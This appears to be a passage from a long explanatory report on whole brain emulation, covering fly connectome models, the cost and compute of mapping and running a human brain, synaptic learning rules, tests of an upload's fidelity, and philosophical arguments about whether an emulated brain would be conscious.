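| Mushroom body (a centre for smell and learning) disabled | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

Minnick and colleagues also replayed the successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off. The fly then reached 2% of the sources, so it had not succeeded earlier just by following a lucky path.

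Eon's video lacked this comparison. Some of the behaviour still comes from added software. A fixed rule turns the leg neurons' activity into forward steps, and the researchers decided that certain mushroom body neurons should affect turning. But the shuffled fly had the same software and mostly failed, so the wiring must have made the difference.

In the same study, the researchers tested the model outside the body on 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, using pass marks set beforehand, and only seven passed. Two of those seven start from steering neurons that increased the drive to the legs on their own side, which would turn the simulated fly the wrong way. Pathways generally passed if they supplied at least about 2% of their target's input.

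*The cyborg fly* (November 2026) ran both the male and the female nervous systems in a loop with a simulated body, covering flight as well as walking. It also replaced the simulated fly's muscles with engineered actuators. Reflexes still worked after the change, but coordinated movement needed substitutes for parts of the system.

### Where mouse work stands

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of the brain, and Januszewski and Jain list a portion of the mouse brain among upcoming mapping projects. If each neuron took as much labour as in the male fly map, mapping a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take about 18,500 person-years, and mouse neurons are larger and more tangled. Software would have to take over nearly all the checking that people now do.

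Computing power is less of an obstacle. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes an earlier project that ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Since no connectome of a mouse's cortex exists, the model's wiring must follow general statistics about cell types, and nobody could match its neurons one by one with those of a real mouse.

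Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its fly video, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That would require someone to produce the map first. (What a human brain would take is a separate calculation.)

The larval zebrafish is an easier next step. It is a vertebrate with a brain small enough to map completely, and because it is transparent, researchers can record activity throughout a living fish's brain and then map that same brain.

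### What the wiring diagram leaves out

Modellers have to guess at the missing information, and some of the failures so far came from a particular guess.

| Not in the connectome | What the fly models assume | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strength of each synapse | Every synapse counts the same | An odour activates 68% of the neurons that encode smells, compared with 5–10% in a real fly |
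| Signalling delays | 1.8 ms everywhere | Precise timing is unreliable |
| Electrical connections between neurons | None | The main escape neuron cannot drive its jump muscle until someone adds the connection by hand |
| Background activity | Every neuron is silent at rest | Inhibitory neurons have nothing to inhibit, so the model misses their effects |
| Neuromodulators, which change how whole circuits respond | None | Hunger, thirst and arousal make no difference, and the model misjudged a feeding neuron that seems to rely on such a chemical |
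| Plasticity | Strengths never change | The fly does not learn |

How much these gaps matter for uploading depends on how well brains tolerate errors. In the reader discussion of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argued that artificial neural networks still work after pruning, rounding and added noise, so a living brain, which evolved to work in much messier conditions, should still work if copied roughly. Another answered that this holds only for independent errors, since a dose of LSD too small to see changes the whole brain by pushing many synapses in the same direction.

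The fly results give some support to both. Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30% weaker or stronger, adjusting the sensory input in some cases to compensate, and the model's accuracy fell only from 91% to 85% or 88%. Yet the flood of activity in response to odours came largely from one class of neuron. To get a realistic response, Minnick and colleagues had to cut those neurons' output to the next stage of the smell pathway to 15% of its original strength. They knew how far to cut because other researchers had measured the response in living flies, but nobody has such a measurement for most circuits in a human brain.

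Better scans could fill in part of the table. Zanichelli and colleagues describe expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. Combined with labels for particular molecules, this would help to identify transmitters and receptors. But they say that inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure is still an unsolved problem, and that recording a brain's activity is often not enough to determine a model's settings. Researchers also need to stimulate neurons and see what follows, which is routine in flies but much harder in people.

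### Learning and individual memories

Standard fly models cannot form a memory, because their connection strengths never change. Minnick and colleagues partly overcame this limit by adding a rule by which dopamine weakens certain outputs of the mushroom body, as it does in real flies. After training, the simulated fly avoided an odour it had previously approached. In the unadjusted network, training weakened the response to every odour about equally. This effect became specific to the trained odour only after the researchers made the cut to 15%. The learning rule came from decades of experiments on living flies, because a wiring diagram does not show how its connections will change.

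An upload that could not learn would form no new memories after the scan. It might recognize an old friend but forget their conversation a minute later.

Copying what one particular animal had learned is a different problem, and nobody has demonstrated it in any species. Each fly connectome comes from a single fly, whose experiences may well have left traces in it. But the successes so far concern feeding, grooming, escape and following smells, which any healthy fly can do. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very alike and that their wiring drives much of their behaviour, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Success with flies is therefore weakest as evidence that an upload could preserve what an individual had learned, which is what a customer would be paying for. Carboncopies Foundation calls an upload a generic model if it does not carry an individual's specific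 memories or synaptic strengths.

Researchers could test this in flies. They could train one fly to avoid one smell and its sister to avoid another, map both brains, and give the maps to modellers who don't know which is which. With ten such pairs, the chance of matching every map to its training by guessing would be 1 in 1,024. The modellers might well fail with today's methods, because a synapse can weaken without disappearing, and the models only count synapses.

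The zebrafish data allow a broader test without any training. A model built from one fish's wiring should predict that fish's brain activity better than a model built from another fish's wiring. This test is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for an individual brain emulation, which must resemble one particular brain more than any other.

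## Estimates of what emulating a human brain would take

Mapping one male fly's nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, and a human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. Estimates for a human brain require so much extrapolation that modest changes in the assumptions produce enormous changes in the answer. Emulating a person's brain would take six steps: preserve the brain, scan it, trace its wiring, work out how its parts function, run the model, and check that the result matches the person.

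### Preserving the brain

Brain cells start to break down within minutes of losing their blood supply. In chemical fixation, technicians stop this decay by pumping aldehydes (small molecules such as formaldehyde) through the blood vessels. The aldehydes tie neighbouring proteins together, which kills the tissue but holds its structure in place.

Vitrification cools the brain without forming ice crystals, which tear cells during ordinary freezing. Technicians replace much of the brain's water with antifreeze and cool it below about −120°C, where the liquid hardens into a glass. Cryonics companies, which store bodies or heads in the hope of reviving people later, use this method because it doesn't lock the proteins together as chemical fixation does. But antifreeze enters the brain slowly and draws water out, so the brain shrinks and its wiring becomes hard to follow. In 2015 Robert McIntyre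 and Gregory Fahy combined fixation and vitrification in rabbits and pigs. They fixed the brain first, which gave the antifreeze time to soak in, and then stored it at −135°C. The synapses still looked well preserved under an electron microscope.

Fixation is enough if the scan follows soon, while cold storage would suit someone waiting for better scanners. Timing is a problem in both cases. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers who map brain structure pump in the fixative as they kill the animal. The same procedure would kill a human customer. Waiting for a natural death risks a period without circulation, when small vessels can clog and keep the fixative out of parts of the brain.

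### Scanning 1,200 cubic centimetres

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes resolve much finer detail, but only at or near a surface, so technicians have to slice the tissue. Zimmer (2025) describes in The New York Times how the MICrONS team hardened a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, shaved it into 28,000 slices and photographed each one. That works out to about 36 nanometres a slice.

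The usual estimate for a human brain starts from a mouse's:

1. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. If each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is 10 nanometres across, the brain contains 5 × 10^17 of them.
2. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Allowing for downtime and changes of sample, one of them records up to 200 million voxels per second.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 microscope-years. Twenty microscopes would need four years.
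4. A human brain, at 1,200 cubic centimetres, is 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

A 2026 memo from the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, uses the same sum but wrongly says that twenty microscopes have already done the mouse scan. The memo's source, Zanichelli and colleagues, wrote that the scan "would take" that long, and the largest piece of mouse brain anyone has densely mapped is the MICrONS cubic millimetre.

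The result depends heavily on voxel size. Zanichelli and colleagues give 10 to 20 nanometres as the usual requirement, and *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) allows a few tens of nanometres. Using 20-nanometre voxels reduces their number by a factor of eight and lowers the total to about 24,000 microscope-years. If the microscopes average only 100 million voxels per second, the original figure doubles.

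The alternative is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until light microscopes can show its synapses. Technicians soak a thin section in chemicals that form a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, anchor the tissue's proteins to it, and add water. The gel expands 4- to 24-fold in every direction. Fluorescent antibodies can then mark the receptors at each synapse, which electron microscopy mostly misses.

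LICONN, the method's leading version for tracing neurons, imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. The memo reduces this to 16,000 by assuming a microscope 56 times faster. Such microscopes exist, but their resolution is not yet good enough to trace every neuron. Scanning a brain in one year would take 16,000 of them, which would cost about $4 billion at up to $250,000 each.

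That is a plausible bet on engineering, though the memo's plan for handling the tissue is optimistic. It divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks, each a millimetre across, and allows about 1.5 hours of work per block. Current protocols typically use sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick, so each block might become 15 or 20 pieces. (An appendix that the AI model Claude mostly wrote has the opposite problem. It says a block would swell to 16 centimetres across, but a sixteenfold expansion gives 1.6 centimetres, so the gel would take up a thousand times less space.)

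### Tracing and proofreading

Software aligns the images and follows each neuron through them. Its two main kinds of mistake are breaking one neuron into pieces and joining two neurons together. An axon a millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, so even rare mistakes add up, and people have to find and correct them.

In a sample of human cortex that Google and Harvard mapped, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At 3.5 hours each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years of 2,000 hours. The rate varies between projects. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports 33 person-years for about 140,000 neurons. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* (2023), a plan for mapping a mouse brain, puts the work at about 100,000 person-years with the technology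 of the time.

| Basis | Hours per neuron | Hours for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fly brain (UKRI) | 0.5 | 40 billion |
| Whole mouse brain, projected (Wellcome) | 2.9 | 250 billion |
| Sample of human cortex (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 3.5 | 300 billion |
| Nearby branches of one large mouse neuron's axon (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 40 | 3.4 trillion |

The 3.5-hour figure could be too low or too high. The first release of the human sample included only 104 proofread cells, and the sample's edges cut off the long axons that would take the most work. But about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells that should take much less time.

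In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that made proofreading 84 times faster on good images. That would reduce the 300 billion hours of proofreading by hand to 3.6 billion, which is still 1.8 million working years. A second improvement of the same size would leave about 21,000 working years, which a large project could manage. Such an improvement is plausible because AI is advancing quickly, and proofreading is the step where it should help most.

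Barcoding could make neurons easier to trace. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, describes a method from the non-profit E11 Bio in which each neuron makes its own random combination of proteins. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 2^18, or 262,144, possible combinations. Software can then match two fragments of a neuron by their barcode even when a slice between them is missing. Payne expects this and related improvements to make mapping at least 100 times cheaper, though he is promoting his own organization's method.

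Living neurons have to make the barcode proteins, so nobody could add barcodes to a brain already in storage. A person who wanted to be uploaded would need gene therapy throughout the brain before the procedure, a drawback that doesn't matter in mice. Zanichelli and colleagues mention an injected virus that reaches 5 to 20% of brain cells.

Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres, with two bytes per voxel, would fill about 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). Google Research estimates up to one zettabyte. Zanichelli and colleagues report that compression can shrink such images 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons, which would reduce the 2.4 zettabytes to about 0.019. Storing that much data would be expensive, but the largest technology companies could do it.

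### Why the cost estimates differ

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), cites the Wellcome report's estimate that one mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million to image and $7–21 billion to proofread. Payne gives the same total for proofreading but also a rate of $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would come to $14–30 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the Wellcome report as putting proofreading at "upwards of $1 billion".

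Wages may explain much of the gap. The 100,000 person-years amount to 200 million hours, which would cost $2 billion at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work. A total of $7–21 billion would require a rate of $35–105 an hour.

Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 emulation report, is far more optimistic than Wellcome because he assumes that software and barcodes will almost eliminate manual proofreading. He sees a path to a mouse connectome for $100 million in about five years, though later in the essay he puts the cost of the first one in the "low hundreds of millions". He multiplies the $100 million by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for a first human connectome. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reaches a similar figure from a trend that puts the cost of mapping one neuron at about $1 by 2030.

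| Estimate for a human brain | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's mouse figures, scaled by volume and number of neurons | Electron microscopy and manual proofreading | $9–27 trillion |
| Schons | First connectome, at current equipment prices | About $100 billion |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | Electron microscope scan only | About $100 billion |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | Expansion scan only, with faster microscopes | About $4 billion |
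| Schons | Complete emulation in the late 2040s | Tens of billions |

Schons therefore expects a complete emulation to cost less than the connectome it needs. His connectome figure uses current prices, so the two figures are compatible only if equipment gets much cheaper before the 2040s. He also allows that the emulation could cost ten times as much.

### Finding the rules by which synapses learn

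A scan records a brain at one moment. To emulate that brain, modellers also need to know how each part responds to its inputs and how those responses change with experience. Working out how each part responds looks manageable, because the physics of a neuron's electrical signals is well understood. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe an experiment in mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength, so a scan could supply some of the strengths that modellers had to guess for the fly.

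Learning is much harder. A common model, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a synapse's strength w according to the order in which its two neurons fire:

Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiving neuron fires after the sending one

Δw = −A₋ × e^(−Δt/τ) if it fires before

Here Δt is the time between the two spikes, A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes, and τ is about 20 milliseconds. If the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds after the sending one, the synapse gains 61% of the maximum; after 60 milliseconds, it gains only 5%. The rule fits some laboratory experiments but does not account for the effects of bursts or firing rates. Real synapses also respond to sleep, stress, hormones and drugs, and over days or weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones.

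To find the true learning rule, researchers would like to examine a synapse in full detail, let the animal live for a day, and examine the same synapse again, but electron and expansion microscopy both destroy the tissue. With laser microscopes, they can revisit the same synapses in a living mouse, but only within about a millimetre of the brain's surface and not in enough detail to see the molecular changes. This makes learning rules the largest unknown in the project. Adding microscopes would not solve the problem, because it would only speed up a scan.

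One alternative is to grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and destroy them at different times to see how far the resulting changes have progressed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and that 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough, or whether neurons learn in a dish as they do in a brain. Another option is to simulate the chemistry, but simulating ten seconds of activity in a single spine (the tiny bump that carries a synapse) took about 2,400 hours of processor time.

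Errors in a learning rule can also accumulate. Making every synapse in a fly model 30% too strong or too weak did only modest damage, because the error stayed the same. But if an upload's rule strengthened some synapses by 0.1% too much each day, they would be 44% too strong after a year and 38 times as strong as they should be after ten years. Real brains have mechanisms that keep synapse strengths within bounds, and the model would need those too.

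The memo compares the likely result to taking a drug that affects learning or mood, and warns that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane". The comparison is partly reassuring, since most people who take antidepressants remain recognizably themselves. But a drug acts on a brain whose other regulation still works, whereas an upload might have errors in that regulation too. People probably share most of these rules, so researchers might need to discover them only once.

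### How many chips?

Zanichelli and colleagues compare models at two levels of detail. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and updates everything 10,000 times a second. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, this takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, and 98% of them go on synapses. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary operations per second, so the model needs:

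1.4 × 10^19 / (6.7 × 10^13) ≈ 200,000 chips

This assumes that the chips always run at full speed, which they wouldn't, and that five compartments are enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, or from 15 H100s to 15 quadrillion, depending on how much biological detail turns out to matter.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a lower figure of 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Most synapses are idle at any moment, so the software can skip each one until a spike arrives. If neurons fire about once a second on average and each arriving spike takes 100 operations, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second. The neurons then account for most of the computation, and fewer than 5,000 chips could in theory run the emulation.

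But the chips also have to hold the state of every synapse in memory, whether it is active or not. The memo puts this at 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes), and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

3 × 10^15 / (8 × 10^10) = 37,500 chips

5 × 10^15 / (8 × 10^10) = 62,500 chips

Only the top of the memo's range meets its own memory requirement. The lower figures depend on deleting the weakest synapses, perhaps 50 to 90% of them in the most aggressive case. By the memo's own account, nobody has validated this in detailed brain models. Such deletion might be acceptable when emulating a generic brain, but in an upload it could erase some of what distinguishes the person being copied.

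Newer chips largely solve the memory problem. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 10,000 to 17,000 of them could hold the model with nothing deleted. Moving data between them could still slow the model down. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They had inferred the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show individual neurons, so the result shows that computers can handle the scale, but not whether the model resembles any particular person.

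The model also needs a body, at least a virtual one. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about how closely this body must match the original. Skilled movements depend on the length and weight of a person's own limbs, and hormones from the rest of the body affect mood. Yet people lose limbs and receive new organs without becoming someone else, which suggests that a roughly suitable body would be enough if the upload can adapt.

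### Checking an upload against the person

Existing and proposed tests of brain models are not designed to identify an individual. ZAPBench, a benchmark based on a larval zebrafish, gives a model ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. The proposed "embodied Turing test" would compare a virtual animal's behavior with a real one's. An upload could pass a human version of either test without matching the particular person it was meant to copy.

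Since the scan destroys the brain, researchers would have to collect everything they needed for comparison beforehand. They could then check three things:

- **Brain activity.** The person listens to stories and looks at pictures in a brain scanner. Given the same stories and pictures, the upload should match these recordings better than an emulation of someone else does. The comparison would be coarse, because a scanner averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and electrodes that can pick out single neurons reach only a tiny part of the brain.
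- **Private memories.** A computer picks 40 random pairs of words, and the person learns them without writing them down. A month later, researchers test the person on 20 pairs, offering four possible partners for each word. Suppose the person gets 14 right. After the scan, the upload should do about as well on the other 20. The chance of getting at least 14 by guessing is about 1 in 34,000, and a chatbot trained on the person's emails could only guess.
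- **Change over time.** The upload takes the same tests of learning, mood and character again and again for months. Its results should vary no more than the person's did over a similar period before the scan.

The memory test is the most convincing, because it requires information that only the original brain contained. But it could miss a faulty learning rule, whose effects might take months to show. Friends and relatives would be useful for judging whether the emulation has the person's character, though a good imitation could fool them.

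### Published timetables

Forecasts in this field have a poor record. In a 2009 lecture, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. His Blue Brain Project had set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. Schons (2025) acknowledges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the project produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with about €1 billion in funding over a decade. Scientists are now confident again that a human brain will eventually be emulated, according to Muir's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article from the Allen Institute for Brain Science.

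In 2023, Wellcome suggested aiming to complete a mouse connectome in 10 to 15 years. In December 2024, Payne predicted that it could take five. Schons expects a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic dates are the 2030s for a mouse emulation and the late 2040s for a human one. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to as late as the end of the century.

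The late 2040s date is for the first human emulations, which Schons expects to combine data from many brains. He considers uploading, or copying a particular person, a further and more speculative step.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also estimates how long the work would take once artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The estimate is about six months if almost everything goes right the first time, and more realistically over a year. AI could do the proofreading and design better experiments, but it could not speed up the chemistry. Preparing the tissue takes weeks, and neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature. Researchers would also want to emulate at least one mouse before they destroyed a human brain.

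Checking the upload would add time. By the memo's estimate, an emulation could run at up to about five times normal speed, so observing a year of its life would take at least ten weeks.

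## Thought experiments on whether an emulated brain would be conscious

An upload could recall the private word pairs, match the original brain's recordings and stay stable for years without being conscious. Consciousness here means experience, or what it is like to see red or have a headache. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. No instrument detects experience directly, so philosophers have mostly argued from imagined cases.

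Most people who expect uploads to be conscious are functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Computational functionalists add that the relevant activity is computation, so any computer running the right program would have a mind.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The best-known argument for this view is in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs. Chalmers claims that two systems have the same experiences if they are in corresponding states and share this organization in enough detail to determine all their behaviour. For a brain, a neuron-by-neuron description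 is probably detailed enough.

The argument starts by supposing that the claim is false:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of your brain has the same organization but no experience.
2. Imagine a series of brains running from yours to the copy. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron, taking in the same signals and sending out the same ones. In each later brain, chips replace a few more.
3. The organization is the same throughout, so everyone in the series behaves exactly as you do.
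4. Your brain has rich experience and the last has none, so somewhere along the series experience either vanishes at a single step or fades.
5. If it vanished at a single step, one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
6. If it fades, consider someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe sees faint pink where you would see bright red, and feels a mild twinge instead of a throbbing headache. But he still says, and judges, that the red is bright and his head is throbbing.
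7. Joe is attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences, and nothing could put him right. That is very implausible.
8. So experience probably does not fade, and the silicon copy is conscious.

Chalmers allows that Joe may be logically possible, but he points out that we know of no case in which experience fades while abilities remain. When people drift off to sleep, for example, both fade. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts, still lists gradual replacement among the reasons for thinking that digital minds are possible.

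### Flipping the switch

The fading qualia argument leaves open whether the copy's experiences are like yours. If the copy sees blue where you see red, and the brain is replaced a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten steps makes a noticeable difference, because red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them.

Someone just before that step could have the next silicon circuit installed as a backup, with a switch between it and the neurons it copies. Flipping the switch would make the apple on the desk look blue instead of red, and flipping it back would make it look red again. Because the organization is the same in both positions, the person would not look startled, hesitate or remark on anything, and would not notice the change even while looking straight at the apple. Chalmers finds this failure to notice even harder to believe than the case of Joe. The same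 set-up works if the chip dims experience instead of changing the colour.

Molecules in a living brain also change constantly while the neurons keep working the same way. Chalmers argues that if a change of material were enough to change experience, our qualia might be changing right now without our noticing. A critic could answer that the brain replaces its molecules with others of the same kind, which is different from replacing cells with silicon.

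Chalmers admits that the argument cannot rule out very slight shifts in shade, or changes at the edge of vision that nobody is attending to. He also admits that it does not directly cover systems that run much faster or slower than a brain, as uploads might, because a circuit running at the wrong speed cannot take over from living neurons. Researchers could still test a version of the system adjusted to normal speed, so an opponent would have to say that speed alone changes experience, which seems arbitrary.

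### Could a rational person be so wrong?

Some people who have lost their sight insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's.

Schwitzgebel (2010) makes a better objection in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. If a chip replaced tissue at the back of the brain, where much of vision takes place, and sent exactly the same signals forward, the regions that form the judgement "I see bright red" would receive the same input as before. It would not be absurd for Joe to miss a real change in his experience, even with sound reasoning, because no trace of the change would reach his introspection.

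The argument may also be circular. Anyone who distrusts the silicon copy's claim to be conscious needs some reason to trust Joe's, since half of Joe's brain is silicon too. If we have to assume that people's reports stay reliable as chips replace their neurons, we are assuming much of what the argument was meant to prove.

But the critics also face a problem. If Joe would make the same judgements about his experience whatever he experienced, it is harder to explain why our judgements about our own experience are right. The argument makes it harder to deny that the copy is conscious, but doesn't prove that it is.

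### Searle's hurricane

The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a hurricane doesn't make anyone wet, so a simulation of a brain, including an emulation, should not produce a mind. He thought the brain produces consciousness biologically, through its particular causal powers, much as the stomach produces digestion, and a computer model of a stomach doesn't digest food, however accurate it is.

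*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) replies to Searle that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated calculator really does add, and digital money is real money, even though a simulated hurricane is not wet. Software can reproduce anything that consists in a pattern of steps, but not what depends on a particular material. The hurricane example therefore supports Searle's argument only if consciousness depends on a particular material, as wetness does, and that is the point in dispute. The neuroscientist Anil Seth co-authored this reply, although he is a leading sceptic about conscious computers.

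Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, ask what a computer would have to do to share a brain's organization instead of just representing it. They describe a machine with two switches. At each tick, the first takes the second's old setting, and the second takes the first's old setting, reversed if the input is 1. The machine's output is the first switch's setting. A table listing the right output for every possible history of inputs would behave identically. But flipping the machine's second switch by hand changes what it does next, and this can't be done to the table because it has no second switch.

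Kanai and Ma hold that a system shares another's organization only if its own physical states play the same roles and respond to interference in the same way. They prove that if consciousness depends only on this organization, any system with the same organization has the same consciousness. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether that assumption is true. A chatbot that only imitates someone's conversation would not meet their standard. A brain emulation is more likely to meet it, because a programmer could silence one simulated neuron and see the same effects as silencing the corresponding neuron in the brain. Kanai and Ma leave open whether the hardware of an ordinary computer would qualify.

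Searle also objected to the replacement story directly. He suggested that as silicon replaces more of your brain, you might feel your experience shrink while you lose control of your body. In his example, a doctor holds up a red object, and you want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

Chalmers has a good reply to this scenario. Panic would be a new mental state, and something in the brain would have to support it. But the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, when they supported thoughts about basketball, and Searle would hardly attribute the panic to the chips.

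Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, revive a similar idea, suggesting that a patient's thoughts might feel more and more "mechanized" or "foreign" until only a talking automaton was left. Their view rests on a form of idealism, in which experience is fundamental and a living, self-maintaining body is what an individual subject looks like from outside. This view avoids the reply only by allowing feelings to change while the brain's functioning stays the same.

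Bekkers and Ciaunica also point out that many amputees find an artificial limb unnatural. But an artificial limb does not work like the old one, and amputees can say that it feels unnatural, whereas Joe's chips do not change anything he does or says.

### Integrated information theory and ordinary computers

Integrated information theory (IIT) ties experience to a physical system's cause–effect structure, or how its present state constrains its past and future. Its measure, Φ (phi), is how much of this structure disappears when you divide the system where the least would be lost. A heap of sand scores about zero, because its grains do little together that they would not do separately.

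Chandaria and colleagues describe an example from a 2024 paper by Findlay and colleagues, in which a network of four on–off units that feed back on one another has a Φ of 391.25. A computer with 117 units, designed to produce the same output, has a Φ of less than 6. According to IIT, something could therefore imitate a conscious system perfectly and have almost no experience. An ordinary computer carries out instructions one after another, so its physical parts have little of the mutual influence that IIT requires, even if its program contains many loops.

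As Chandaria and colleagues point out, the computer in this example matches the network's outputs but not its internal steps, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation. The objection also applies to emulations, because under IIT, consciousness depends on the physical circuits and not the program. But a machine with a separate device for each neuron, physically wired like the brain, might score high. IIT is therefore an objection to running an upload on ordinary computers, but not to artificial brains in general.

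Chalmers tries to get from a brain of chips to an ordinary computer by the same gradual method. He imagines a tiny person doing the job of each neuron. Each worker then takes over more neurons, keeping written records of their states, until a single clerk does all the work. He argues that if the organization survives in the records, so does the experience, though it would not be the clerk's. The same reasoning would apply to an ordinary computer, which is in effect a very fast clerk. This conclusion is much harder to accept than the claim that a brain of chips would be conscious.

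Kanai and Ma question how IIT chooses its units. They argue that treating a computer's hardware elements as the units is a choice made by an outside observer, and that combinations of elements might better capture the computer's own organization. IIT also assumes that a system is conscious only at the level of description at which it is most integrated. Without that assumption, an emulation could be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, regardless of whether it was conscious at the level of its transistors. Kanai and Ma claim that IIT's conclusion about emulations depends on this assumption, but not that the assumption is wrong.

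IIT also implies that dancing qualia are possible. If surgeons could switch someone between a brain circuit and a computer that did the same job, the person's experience might change without their noticing. A defender of IIT therefore needs something like Schwitzgebel's point about introspection.

### Seth's case for living brains

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that engineers deliberately separated software from hardware, whereas evolution had no reason to do the same. In a brain, signalling is closely tied to the chemistry that keeps each cell alive. Living tissue must also resist decay continuously, while an algorithm is the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between steps.

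Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* lists processes that digital computation might not capture exactly, including continuous electromagnetic fields, fine timing and chemicals that diffuse between cells. Seth also proposes that feeling comes from the way the brain keeps the body alive. The brain constantly predicts the body's state, such as its heart rate and blood sugar, and we experience these predictions as emotions and moods. An upload could have a virtual heart, but a fault in it would threaten the upload's survival only if a programmer had arranged it that way.

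These arguments show that brains are very unlike computers, but they do less to show that the differences matter for experience. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Kanai and Ma ask biological naturalists to specify what the biological material does for consciousness, because another material might be able to do the same. Chandaria and colleagues note on the functionalists' behalf that self-maintenance may be just the way consciousness happened to evolve.

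But everything generally agreed to be conscious is alive, so functionalists are extrapolating a long way too. Seth does not rule out artificial consciousness, and thinks it becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

### Can a chip do a neuron's job?

Seth also says the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle", because nobody could build a perfect silicon neuron. Some neurons apparently fire to clear metabolic waste, so a perfect copy would need a silicon metabolism as well.

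In *The Cyborg Myth*, the text of a February 2026 talk, Jaeger compares the brain with the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one. A plank has a fixed job, and anyone can check that a new one does it, but a neuron's behaviour keeps changing and depends on its history, neighbouring cells and the chemicals around it. Jaeger concludes that nobody could list all of a neuron's functions in advance, even in principle, so nobody could know that a chip performed them all.

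Chalmers had already answered a version of this objection. If silicon cannot do what neurons do, no silicon copy has the same organization, so his principle about systems that share an organization is unaffected. But Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar cells to have the required organization, so Chalmers could be right even if every upload is unconscious.

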